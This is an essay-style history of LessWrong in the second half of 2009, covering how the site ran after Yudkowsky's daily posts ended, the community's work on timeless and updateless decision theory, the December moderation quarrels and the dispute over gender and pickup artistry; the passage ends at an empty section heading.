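# LessWrong from July to December 2009, after Yudkowsky's daily posts ended

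## How the site ran without a daily author

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality, meaning how people form beliefs and make decisions and how they could do both better. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with two main writers, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), an AI safety nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he hoped some of his readers would help with its work. From August 2007 he posted almost every day on rationality and AI. These essays are called the Sequences because they built on one another in linked series. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's history page, his posts seeded a new site with Reddit-style software, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Other people began posting on the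 new site in early March.

LessWrong had a daily author for less than two months. On 27 April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote in "The End (of Sequences)" that choosing among good causes depends partly on who could take your place, and that he was easier to replace on LessWrong than elsewhere. He also said he felt burned out on writing. He planned to take a short vacation, study mathematics over the summer and then produce a book. He would post at most once a week at first, and later turn his attention away from the site altogether. If there was to be a lasting community, he wrote, "it needs to set itself up to run without me". Somebody or something still had to do his work, and he left open whether that would be one person, many people or a karma system, which scores posts, comments and users by readers' votes.

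By the start of July, readers had gone two months without a daily essay, but Yudkowsky was still posting. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, by riceissa, lists 39 posts from July to December, and "Privileging the Hypothesis", a September essay missing from that list, makes 40. That is about one and a half a week, so he exceeded his limit. But judging by their titles, roughly a dozen are meetup notices, links, quotation threads and announcements. Without those, he wrote about one essay or story a week, close to what he had said he would do.

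Yudkowsky's pace varied widely around that average. He published eight posts between 3 and 10 September and five between 19 and 22 December. Between 10 October and 3 December he published seven, nearly all of them notices, links or quotation threads. For almost eight weeks the site had almost no essays from its founder and relied on other writers.

### Posting, voting and promotion

On Overcoming Bias, outside contributors had sent their articles to the editors, who decided what to publish. LessWrong let members publish directly, and readers voted on the posts afterwards. Posting required a small amount of karma (20 points, or possibly 40; even regular users were unsure), which a newcomer could earn by writing comments that readers liked. Each upvote gave the author a point and each downvote took one away, and until late December this was the same for posts and comments. The software hid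 comments that fell to around −4 unless readers clicked to see them.

Every post appeared on a page of new posts, but only those an editor promoted reached the front page. In April Yudkowsky had called promotion the last thing that explicitly depended on him. He mostly followed readers' votes, with a lower bar for posts he thought were better, and he planned to start handing the job to co-editors "shortly". It is not clear that he did so in 2009. In December a commenter still described him as the person who chose what went on the front page, said he often promoted the wrong posts, and recommended going straight to the new ones.

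The site also had a wiki, which opened in May. Yudkowsky had once wanted a set of small books to make two years of essays easier to find and use, and he thought the wiki might do much of this instead. The wiki's list of posts has a column for the concepts each post introduced or discussed, so that a later writer could link to a short definition instead of explaining the concept.

Anyone with a question or a link but no essay could post it in the monthly open thread. The threads had no fixed host, and taw started August's, Allan Crossman September's and gwern October's. August's thread drew 193 comments. GreaterWrong (2009), an alternative site for reading LessWrong's archive, lists 436 for October's and 275 for December's. In *Open Thread October 2009* (2009), one member asked whether intermittent fasting was a better bet for a longer life than waiting for future technology, and another passed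 on a brain-scanning study of religious belief. A third linked to a video of Yudkowsky and the statistician Andrew Gelman discussing probability and suggested that it deserved its own post, which it got on 13 October. Members could therefore use the open thread to try out a topic before anyone wrote a post about it.

Members also posted favourite lines in quotation threads for others to vote on and argue over. Quite a lot of the site's conversation took place in threads like these, whose opening posts contained almost nothing. October's quotation thread received 284 comments and November's 281, more than nearly all the essays of those months.

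### Who wrote the posts

The LessWrong Wiki lists posts in order with their authors. It shows 308 posts by 89 people, from "Open Thread: July 2009" to "New Year's Predictions Thread". Nine people wrote 130 of them, or 42 percent.

| Author | Posts | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 37 | The Sword of Good |
| Wei Dai | 21 | The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies |
| taw | 14 | Contrarianism and reference class forecasting |
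| Phil Goetz | 11 | Reason as memetic immune disorder |
| cousin_it | 11 | Formalized math: dream vs reality |
| Stuart Armstrong | 10 | Extreme risks: when not to use expected utility |
| Alicorn | 9 | The First Step is to Admit That You Have a Problem |
| Kaj Sotala | 9 | Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal? |
| Yvain (Scott Alexander) | 8 | Doing your good deed for the day |

Forty-four of the 89 authors, including Robin Hanson, posted only once.

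Yudkowsky was still the most frequent author by a wide margin, but his share had fallen. PeterS (2009), in *An account of what I believe to be inconsistent behavior*, counted 682 posts between 5 March and 14 December, 108 of them by Yudkowsky. Subtracting the wiki's figures for July onwards leaves about 400 posts for the spring and early summer. Yudkowsky wrote roughly one in five of those, compared with about one in eight in the second half of the year. No single person took over from him. Wei Dai came nearest, with much of his output on decision theory and probability. When Yudkowsky announced the end of the Sequences, one reader joked that the community would now have to cheer Yvain on to post daily, but Yvain wrote eight posts in six months.

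The wiki's list leaves out at least five meetup notices, including ones for Boston, New Haven and Philadelphia, so the true total is a little above 308. The archive pages overcount. GreaterWrong's page for late November and early December includes a run of short posts by Katja Grace, with no votes or comments, which the site imported later from elsewhere, so nobody was reading them on LessWrong in 2009.

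Post scores are a poor guide to what readers thought at the time, because people kept voting for years and a single vote can now be worth more than one point. Yudkowsky's "The 9/11 Meta-Truther Conspiracy Theory" has 46 points in riceissa's list, whose latest entry dates from December 2018, and 99 on GreaterWrong. Comment counts are more reliable, since most people stop commenting on a post within days or weeks.

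### From a diagnosis to a murder trial

The highest-scoring post of October was a personal announcement rather than an argument about rationality. In "Dying Outside", on 5 October, the cryptographer Hal Finney told readers that he had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body while mostly sparing the mind, and that he hoped to go on living and working through it. The post now has 402 points, against 152 for the next one that month, a gap that later votes can't easily explain. Votes and comments clearly measured different things. Finney's post drew 91 comments, fewer than the 111 on taw's post about medical treatment for shortness, which has 10 points and where readers argued with taw.

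Members argued most in December, about whether Amanda Knox was guilty of murder. An Italian court had just convicted Knox, an American student, of killing her British housemate, Meredith Kercher. On 9 December a member called komponisto posted "You Be the Jury", a survey asking readers how likely they thought it was that the defendants were guilty. It drew 266 comments. Four days later he posted "The Amanda Knox Test". He thought Knox was innocent, and that a person who weighed the evidence properly could judge the case better after an hour online than the court had in a year. The post drew 649 comments, the most of any that month, and a revision the next day drew 26 more.

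The case suited the site because members often discussed calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they turn out to be right, and here they had to give a probability for a question with no agreed answer. Italy's highest court finally cleared Knox in 2015, which counts in komponisto's favour, but one case is weak evidence that an hour online is generally more reliable than a court.

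Elsewhere, the topics varied so widely that it's hard to say what would have been off topic. In these months people wrote about parapsychology as a control group for science, the Lisbon Treaty, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and akrasia, the ancient Greek word for failing to do what you think you should. They also fought at length over gender. The site had no written rule about what belonged on it, which became a problem in December.

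### The December quarrels

On 13 December, the same day as the main Knox post, a member called mormon2 posted *A question of rationality* (2009), an attack on Yudkowsky. Part of it concerned Friendly AI, then the term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. mormon2 asked whether the world could really be at stake if the leading champion of Friendly AI felt free to take time off from the problem to write a book about rationality. The post has fifty votes and a score of zero. Yudkowsky replied that he would have been more forgiving of a comment in the open thread, and that the question belonged on the Singularity Institute's blog because LessWrong was about human rationality, not about the institute or himself.

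PeterS also had a low opinion of mormon2's post, but this reply annoyed him enough to write his own post on 17 December. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had published several posts about himself on LessWrong, had answered comments from other websites in full posts, and had recently approved a question-and-answer session about himself. To PeterS, ruling out a critical post because it was about Yudkowsky therefore looked like a rule made up for the occasion. He had searched for posted rules on suitable topics and for a list of moderators but found neither, and he feared that Yudkowsky might be the only moderator.

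The replies were mostly unsympathetic. One longtime contributor was happy to have Yudkowsky as "king of this place" because it avoided a lot of politics. Other commenters made a more serious defence, arguing that a blog needs far fewer formal checks on whoever runs it than a country does, because an unhappy blogger can easily move to another blog while a citizen is usually stuck. This argument has some merit, but it applies better to websites in general than to LessWrong in 2009. PeterS had written that he knew of no other decent community with the same aim, which made the site hard to leave for anyone who wanted that particular conversation. His factual complaint that an attentive member still could not find out who the editors were, eight months after Yudkowsky had promised co-editors, also went largely unanswered.

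Yudkowsky responded by proposing that complaints of this kind go into a single thread for discussing the site itself. He asked people to vote his comment up if they agreed and not to vote it down if they disagreed. This caused trouble because he had left out the second comment that people running polls customarily added for readers to vote down, so that the poll earned its author no karma.

Carl Shulman opened the "December 2009 Meta Thread" about two hours after PeterS's post, and it drew 77 comments. Someone who could delete comments called mormon2 a pure troll and offered to start removing everything he wrote, if nobody minded. Someone else objected that members needed practice in handling trolls and that mormon2 made "a perfectly good training dummy". Members also disagreed about karma. One said the scores drew attention away from the arguments and kept him from posting more, while another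 said they would probably never have commented without karma. Another complaint was that a good post took far longer to write than a comment, yet a funny one-liner could earn just as much karma, so anyone who wanted a high score would do best to stop writing posts.

A few days later the site changed the rule. On 22 December, Yudkowsky opened a thread called "Karma Changes", where wmoore, the programmer who maintained the software, explained that each vote on a post would now be worth ten points to its author, up or down. One commenter thought a factor of two or three would have been enough, because posts already attracted more votes than comments, and said that members should have been able to discuss the change first. wmoore answered that he had only implemented what he was told to. A self-described professional computer ethicist objected, comparing this to following orders under the Nazis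 and citing the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software had killed patients. Others found this unkind and thought that Yudkowsky, if anyone, should have consulted the members.

*Zero-based karma coming through* (Yudkowsky, 2009) had announced an earlier revision of the scoring in April, but the new rule mattered more because the site now depended on its members for posts. It rewarded the people who wrote them, as intended, but it also penalized bad posts heavily. If the minimum for posting was 20 points, a single net downvote could stop a newcomer who had just reached it from posting again.

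## From timeless to updateless decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions, and in 2009 it was the subject on which LessWrong members came closest to doing research together. They did most of the work between July and September, in posts and long comment threads. They started from a theory that Yudkowsky had often mentioned but never written up, and tested their ideas on problems in which someone predicts your choice before you make it.

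### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, you face two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you may take that box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor, whom LessWrong members call Omega, put the million in only if it expected you to take that box alone. Omega has already set up the boxes by the time you choose.

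Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what your action causes. Nothing you do now can change the contents of the boxes, so taking both leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one, whatever they contain. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you treat your action as evidence and judge it by how well off you would expect to be on learning that you had done it. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one box. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford traced the conflict to different assumptions about how your choice and the prediction depend on each other.

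EDT has its own problem case, the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Giving up cigarettes won't remove the lesion, yet under EDT you should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that you have it.

On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem that neither theory solves. Omega, who never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. On heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game, and you will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once the coin has come up tails, paying just costs you $100.

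Under both CDT and EDT, you should refuse to pay. Paying can't change how the coin fell, and once you have seen tails, it isn't evidence of anything good either. Yet an EDT agent would have agreed to pay if asked before it learned the result. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, so would a CDT agent if it could commit before Omega scanned it to make the prediction. Both theories are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that an agent following either one would sometimes want to commit in advance to a choice it would later reject. In July, a member returned to the subject in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) and called Nesov's problem "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW".

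### An unpublished theory and its gaps

On 20 July, nearly three months after he stopped posting daily, Yudkowsky described what his theory could and could not do. *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (Yudkowsky, 2009) opens with Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town if you will pay $100 on arrival. A follower of CDT would have no reason to pay once in town, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves without them.

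Yudkowsky said that timeless decision theory (TDT) handled this case, and also Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He said it was also reflectively consistent on these problems, meaning that an agent using it would not choose to rewrite itself to use another theory. But explaining it properly would take a long series of posts, he said, and this wasn't his highest writing priority unless someone let him do a PhD on it.

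He then listed the problems he couldn't solve. In his version of the coin problem, which had bigger stakes, Omega asks for $1,000 on heads and would have paid $1,000,000 on tails. He was sure that you should pay, but wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." By the time Omega asks, a TDT agent already knows that it isn't getting the million.

Robin Hanson raised another puzzle. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, which leaves everyone in the new majority better off. Each new majority can be broken up in the same way, so the process never ends. A commenter pointed out that game theorists already knew this as a game with an "empty core". Yudkowsky was also stuck on cases where each agent's choice depends on how the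 other's choice depends on its own, because this creates an infinite regress unless the two agents' situations are symmetrical.

He posted all this because a participant in the Singularity Institute's summer project had asked for a piece of Friendly AI work that others could take on separately. Readers wanted to see the theory first, and one compared him to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

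### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai saw "little hope that Eliezer will publish his Timeless Decision Theory any time soon", so he put together an alternative from ideas in the forum and some of his own. He posted it on 13 August as *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). People later called it updateless decision theory (UDT), a name the original post didn't use.

Dai asks you to imagine that you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You know your own source code, S. You have an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data, and you must return an output, Y. Every program that runs S on X will get Y back, so your choice affects how all those programs continue. It also affects programs that run a different but logically equivalent algorithm, which a predictor might use to model you.

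The physical universe counts as one more program with S somewhere inside it. Since the AI may not know which program describes its universe, its designer gives it a list of world-programs, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function, U, over the combined histories E1, E2 and so on that those programs might produce. On receiving X, the AI goes through the possible outputs. For each Y, a subroutine that Dai called a "mathematical intuition" estimates the probability, P_Y, of each combination of histories if S returns Y. The AI then returns whichever Y gives the highest value of

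Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories. At no stage does the AI use X to rule out some worlds and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which is what Bayesian updating would involve.

This makes the difference in counterfactual mugging. Dai's program starts the AI with $100 and asks for the money on heads, while Nesov's original asks on tails, but nothing depends on which side it is. On heads, the program runs S and subtracts $100 if S gives the money. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on heads, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S gives. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

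| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI has seen heads, but the sum still includes the tails run because it depends on what S does. The expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, the same margin as in Nesov's calculation. Even if Omega is imperfect, paying is better at these stakes as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

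An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In Dai's second example, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and predicts the chance of red before each draw. A logarithmic rule scores the predictions. The best policy is to return the fraction of remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball the AI says 4/9, as a Bayesian would. X still affects what the AI does because S can return a different Y for each X.

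### Yudkowsky's reply

Dai's post prompted Yudkowsky to publish a summary of his theory. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), posted on 19 August, began with Dai's complaint that people would have wasted less time guessing if Yudkowsky had said earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know, such as the result of a long multiplication you haven't done yet.

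Yudkowsky explained it with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Even if you know everything about how each one is built, learning that the calculator on Mars displays 56,088 will make you expect the same number on Venus, though neither calculator affects the other. He concluded that a causal diagram of the situation needs a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both displays.

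Your decision is also the result of a computation, and in Newcomb's problem both your action and Omega's prediction depend on it. Under TDT, you choose as if you were setting that result wherever the computation runs. If the result is "take one box", Omega will have predicted it and the million will be there. The lesion in the smoking problem doesn't depend on the computation, so a TDT agent can smoke. Yudkowsky thought TDT would solve 95 percent of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature, but he admitted that he had no complete method for drawing the diagrams. Gary Drescher, who had discussed similar problems in his book *Good and Real*, proposed a rival theory in the comments. Yudkowsky's answer became the post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009).

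*Ingredients* credits Nesov and Dai with possibly solving the coin problem. Nesov explained in a comment that a TDT agent chooses an action in each state of knowledge, while a UDT agent chooses a whole strategy that assigns an action to every state of knowledge. A TDT agent that has seen how the coin landed no longer takes the other outcome into account. Nesov added that such an agent would want to rewrite itself to be more like UDT, which is the argument Yudkowsky had used against CDT. But he thought UDT was consistent almost by definition and gave little guidance on how to find the right strategy.

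### Updating in the green room

In September Yudkowsky's "Outlawing Anthropics" presented a case where updating seemed to mislead even without a predictor. The case involves anthropic reasoning, in which you draw conclusions from the fact that you exist or from where you find yourself. Someone looks up a binary digit of pi that you don't know and uses it as a coin flip. On heads, he creates 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, he creates 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake in a green room, and because 18 of the 20 possible green rooms exist on heads, you update your probability of heads from 50 to 90 percent.

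He then offers a bet to all the copies in green rooms. If they all say yes, he will pay $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red room. You care about the other copies, so you add up everyone's gains and losses. The total is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 for heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 for tails.

- After updating, the bet is worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60, so you say yes.
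- Before the experiment, a policy of saying yes in green rooms is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so you would want your copies to say no.

This is dynamic inconsistency again, and UDT avoids it by judging the policy from the start. But the case doesn't prove that 90 percent is the wrong probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of responsibility for the result. In Yudkowsky's simpler version of the bet, a yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If each copy takes 1/18 of the responsibility on heads and 1/2 on tails, a yes is worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copies refuse while still believing the probability is 90 percent.

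Yudkowsky disliked this suggestion, but he was also reluctant to abandon anthropic reasoning because, without it, he saw no way to reject the idea that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind briefly formed by random fluctuations. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that rules for anthropic updating are independently justified as ways of forming beliefs, even if they give awkward results when combined with EDT. That seems right. The green-room bet is a good reason to be careful about going from beliefs to group decisions, but a weaker reason to stop updating.

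On 16 September, Dai discussed a related puzzle from academic game theory in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). A driver passes up to two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1.33, when p = 2/3. But once he reaches an exit, he may reason that it could be the second. Drivers who use p = 2/3 are at the first exit 60 percent of the times they reach one. If he therefore assigns a 60 percent chance to being at the first, the obvious calculation gives a new best p of 1/3. Drivers who use 1/3 average only 1, whereas a driver following UDT keeps to the original plan of 2/3.

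Readers gave 17 and 22 points to two comments that found mistakes in the driver's reasoning, and Yudkowsky was delighted. One commenter wondered whether a blog with karma might be a far better way to study decision theory than peer-reviewed journals. Dai replied that he wanted a general algorithm that chose correctly and also made sense as an account of belief, and that finding the mistakes had never been the problem. UDT didn't quite qualify because it never used the probability of being at either exit. In 2016 Yudkowsky added a note to his comment saying that Dai was right and that he himself had misunderstood the point.

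Other members wrote more systematically. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, announced a series on 25 August and in September examined what it means to say an agent "could" have acted differently. She thought Judea Pearl's work on causality helped but left at least three alternatives open. Stuart Armstrong wrote about the limits of expected utility. His later report *Anthropic decision theory* dealt with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember the earlier waking. He asked what she should do instead of what probability she should assign to heads.

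### What was missing from UDT

Dai had acknowledged two large gaps. First, the mathematical intuition was a placeholder for a theory of logical uncertainty that nobody had. He remarked in a comment that people didn't even know how to assign a probability to a statement such as P = NP. Second, the AI's designer would have to translate people's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs, and people can't state what they want in anything like that form.

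The lack of a theory of logical uncertainty matters most when agents deal with each other. Suppose that two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second can fully simulate the first. The simulation removes the second player's uncertainty about the first player's move, so the correlation between them disappears and the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so the second player's extra computing power leaves both worse off. Dai described this problem in August but had no solution.

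TDT had trouble with other agents as well. A comment under *Ingredients* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which you submit an AI to play for you. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Your opponent is a TDT agent that knows what kind of AI you submitted, but thinks it equally likely that it is playing yours or another TDT agent. If you submit a CDT agent, your opponent expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, since other TDT agents will do whatever it does. It therefore cooperates, and your AI defects and gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT agent, it would have earned only 5. Yudkowsky replied that TDT had never covered problems of this type, but he found the case interesting.

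Dai found a flaw in his own algorithm in February 2010. Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to pick A or B. Each copy gets $10 if they pick differently. The August algorithm looks for the best output for the input it has received, and nothing about the number 1 makes A better than B, so both copies may pick the same letter. Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input. It might choose "A if 1, B if 2". Both copies run the same code, so they choose the same mapping, and copy 1 picks A while copy 2 picks B. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalized the change by having the mathematical intuition estimate the probability of histories given a whole mapping instead of one input and one output. Nesov had already described UDT as choosing a strategy, but the algorithm only did so explicitly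 after this repair.

### Why pay when you have already lost?

A reader raised the most natural objection to UDT in the comments on Nesov's original post. The reader saw no reason to hand over the money once the coin had landed against you and there would be no second round.

The usual reply appeals to commitment. If Omega had told you that you lost $10,000 because you would have refused to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Both outcomes were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when asked. A UDT agent acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes this as cooperating with your past self, and treats it as separate from decision theory but leading to the same choices.

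This reply works well for someone writing an AI's decision procedure, which was Dai's setting, because the programmer chooses before the coin falls. It's less convincing for a person who made no commitment and has already seen the coin land tails, because wanting to have been a certain sort of person isn't obviously a reason to lose $100 today. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a similar objection to functional decision theory, a successor to TDT, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see the million but, under the theory, seeing it is irrelevant to your choice.

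Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega was less than about 33 percent. Most people would consider both meetings absurdly unlikely, so the answer depends on a prior that is very hard to defend. Omega's appearance doesn't settle the question for a UDT agent, because the agent judges its policy from before that happened.

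### What became of UDT

Yudkowsky (2010) gave the full account of TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He presented it as an extension of causal decision networks and claimed that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. He and Nate Soares published functional decision theory in October 2017, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai didn't adopt functional decision theory. Soares has said that Dai objects to its reliance on causal diagrams and prefers something closer to EDT, in which you condition on your choice under logical uncertainty.

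Dai also became less confident that his work on UDT had settled much. In 2011 he proposed another version, UDT2, on a private mailing list, and in September 2023 he published "UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever". Martín Soto published "Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems" in February 2024. One worry in these later discussions is that an agent that never revises its prior may be stuck with a bad one and may find it harder to coordinate with agents whose priors differ.

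As of January 2025, *Updateless Decision Theory* still described logical uncertainty as not properly formalized, more than fifteen years after Dai had left a placeholder for it. In March, Cole Wyeth wrote that existing versions of UDT test the limits of Bayesianism, and in July wrote about the pitfalls of building UDT agents. In November, Abram Demski posted another variant, "Geometric UDT".

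## The dispute over gender and pickup artistry

Nearly all of LessWrong's readers in 2009 were men. Scott Alexander, who posted as Yvain, surveyed them that spring, and five of the 166 people who answered, about 3 percent, were women. A 20-year-old woman wrote in July that she had been reading for over a year but wasn't counted in the survey, and that she hardly ever commented because everyone there impressed her so much.

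Yudkowsky had already raised the imbalance on 16 April in *Of Gender and Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which lists nine possible causes. Perhaps the site had too much arguing, which men put up with more easily. Perhaps male writers attract male readers, or girls learn that logic is unfeminine, or men are by nature more drawn to strange ideas with big promises. Perhaps women were reading but commented less, or used names that hid their sex. Yudkowsky had noticed that meetups were better balanced than the comment threads, but he doubted that this last cause explained everything. He said he wanted to create rationalists, not female rationalists in particular, but he didn't want to lose half the audience for "some silly avoidable reason".

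Anna Salamon replied that the several programmes for women in mathematics she had attended as a student were all lousy. She said they usually brought in more women by watering down what had made the subject distinctive. She preferred to look for skills that many women already practised and that would add to rationality, such as understanding your own motives or dealing with other people.

### Why pickup advice appealed to some members

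Some of the men already looked to pickup artistry (PUA) for help in dealing with other people. PUA is a body of advice, traded among men, on how to attract and seduce women. Pickup artists often study men who are "naturals" with women and try to learn what they do. Its supporters on LessWrong saw pickup as rationality applied to ordinary life. They thought conventional wisdom had little to offer on attraction, partly because of political correctness. Pickup also drew on evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by how it helped our ancestors to reproduce. Many members already found such explanations convincing. Yudkowsky thought a typical reader of the site was fairly likely to go looking for "a detailed manual that solves your problems".

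However, HughRistik, who defended pickup as a subject for the site, had pointed out that a technique can work even if the theory behind it is false. He also thought that pickup artists oversimplified women because they relied on the examples that came most easily to mind, and that some of their practices were unethical.

### What Alicorn asked for

The dispute began when a commenter wrote that most people on LessWrong didn't value social status enough, and that the men in particular undervalued sex "with extremely attractive women that money and status would get them". Alicorn objected to the idea of "getting" women, and on 19 July she posted *Sayeth the Girl* (Alicorn, 2009).

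As far as she could tell, she was the most active woman on the site. She said feminism wasn't her pet topic and that she was very hard to offend, so if people there had offended her without trying, something was wrong. Other members had supported her, but usually only after she complained, and some of the comments she objected to were still getting upvotes. She was tired of being "the feminism police" and asked for help.

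She wanted fewer comments that objectified women, by which she meant treating or discussing a person as an object instead of an autonomous being. She also wanted writers to stop making the people in their examples male by default, and to stop making sweeping generalizations about women without overwhelming hard data. She objected to "fawning admiration" of pickup artists who had become famous by systematically manipulating women. She asked anyone who needed to refer to a pickup artist admiringly to choose one whose methods didn't depersonalize women, and to say so. She also hoped for more attention to the advantages men have.

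Many commenters agreed with at least some of this, but her opening put several of them off. She wrote there that the post was unlikely to interest anyone prone to dismissing women's complaints as whining. One reader took this to mean that she would call anyone who disagreed a sexist.

### Five follow-up posts in four days

By 23 July, five other members had written posts in response. The first was *Being Saner About Gender and Rationality* (Roko, 2009), which treated her appeal as the start of a political faction. Roko feared that every later debate would become a proxy war between feminists and "masculinists". He announced that he would delete his account and return under another name, recommended that Alicorn do the same, and begged everyone never to raise the issue again. He argued that a 95 percent male community that reasoned well was worth more to the world than an 80 percent male one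 crippled by a feud.

Alicorn refused, because she used the same name everywhere online and stood by what she wrote. Someone else compared the plan to "shooting off your arm to cure a bee-sting". Roko's fear had some basis, since one member who shared Alicorn's view of the offending comments reported losing karma on roughly 80 unrelated comments, and suspected that someone who disagreed about gender was responsible. But Roko assumed in his comparison that the site had to choose between women and good reasoning, and another commenter asked why it couldn't have a community that was 80 percent male and also solved this problem.

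Roko had also written that Alicorn's brain was hard-wired to see any argument as a moral crusade. He then said that he had just objectified her, and that this was a useful way to make sense of reality. A commenter replied that he had confused objectification with reductionism, the view that minds are physical systems made of parts. Hardly anyone on LessWrong disputed reductionism, so feminists had to be complaining about something else. Alicorn agreed that his sentence wasn't an example of what she meant, though she thought it was false.

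Yudkowsky offered a different explanation on 21 July in *Of Exclusionary Speech and Gender Politics* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He imagined a story about Frank, who must give his brother an alibi to save him from a murder charge. Frank tricks a cab driver into waiting outside an apartment, then goes to a bar to find any woman who will go home with him. Frank uses both as means to an end, yet Yudkowsky bet that the story wouldn't bother female readers. He suspected that they were bothered instead by writing that assumed there were no women in the audience. This is plausible, but his only evidence was his own guess about how women would react to Frank.

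He therefore proposed that LessWrong should try not to make either gender feel unwelcome, while taking no position on gender politics and preferably not discussing it. If a woman said a comment made her feel excluded, the commenter should listen and not tell her she had misunderstood. He sided with Alicorn on pickup. He too could feel its "locker-room ambiance", and he wrote that if it was giving one whole gender the wrong impression, "I say the hell with it". But he didn't ban the topic. He thought downvoting a comment to −5 was enough to show disapproval, and he opposed deleting such comments or banning the people who wrote them.

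He also said that if a woman ever called all evolutionary psychology a patriarchal plot, a female rationalist should be the one to rebuke her. Alicorn asked whether she could "deputize" some men, since there were so few women to do this. Several people disliked the idea. One doubted that "anatomical credentials" were much use, given how readers had treated her own post.

On 23 July Wei Dai proposed a general explanation of offence in *The Nature of Offense* (Dai, 2009). He argued that people give offence when they imply that a person or group has or should have low status, and that people take offence to defend that person's or group's status. He thought this covered the explanations others had proposed, such as being treated as a non-person or as an outsider whom the writer hadn't thought of as a reader, since both imply low status. The member orthonormal had blamed writing that analyses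 a group from outside when the reader belongs to it, and Dai noted that researchers usually have higher status than the people they study. He asked writers to avoid giving offence where this didn't affect their point, and readers to be less sensitive when an important idea couldn't be separated from its implications about status.

Many readers found this explanation obviously right once they had seen it. One remarked that it applied to both sides, since pickup talk implied that women should rank low and attacks on it implied that everyone should shun the men who liked it. But "status" is loose enough to fit almost anything. A commenter asked whose status falls when someone makes a mistake and swears at no one in particular, and another pointed out that people also use offence to gain status, and sometimes enjoy it too much. The site's later reference entry, *Offense* (Vladimir_Nesov and PeerInfinity,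 2011), also explained offence by status and hypothesised that people feel it when they perceive an attempt to gain status.

### Did pickup talk belong on the site?

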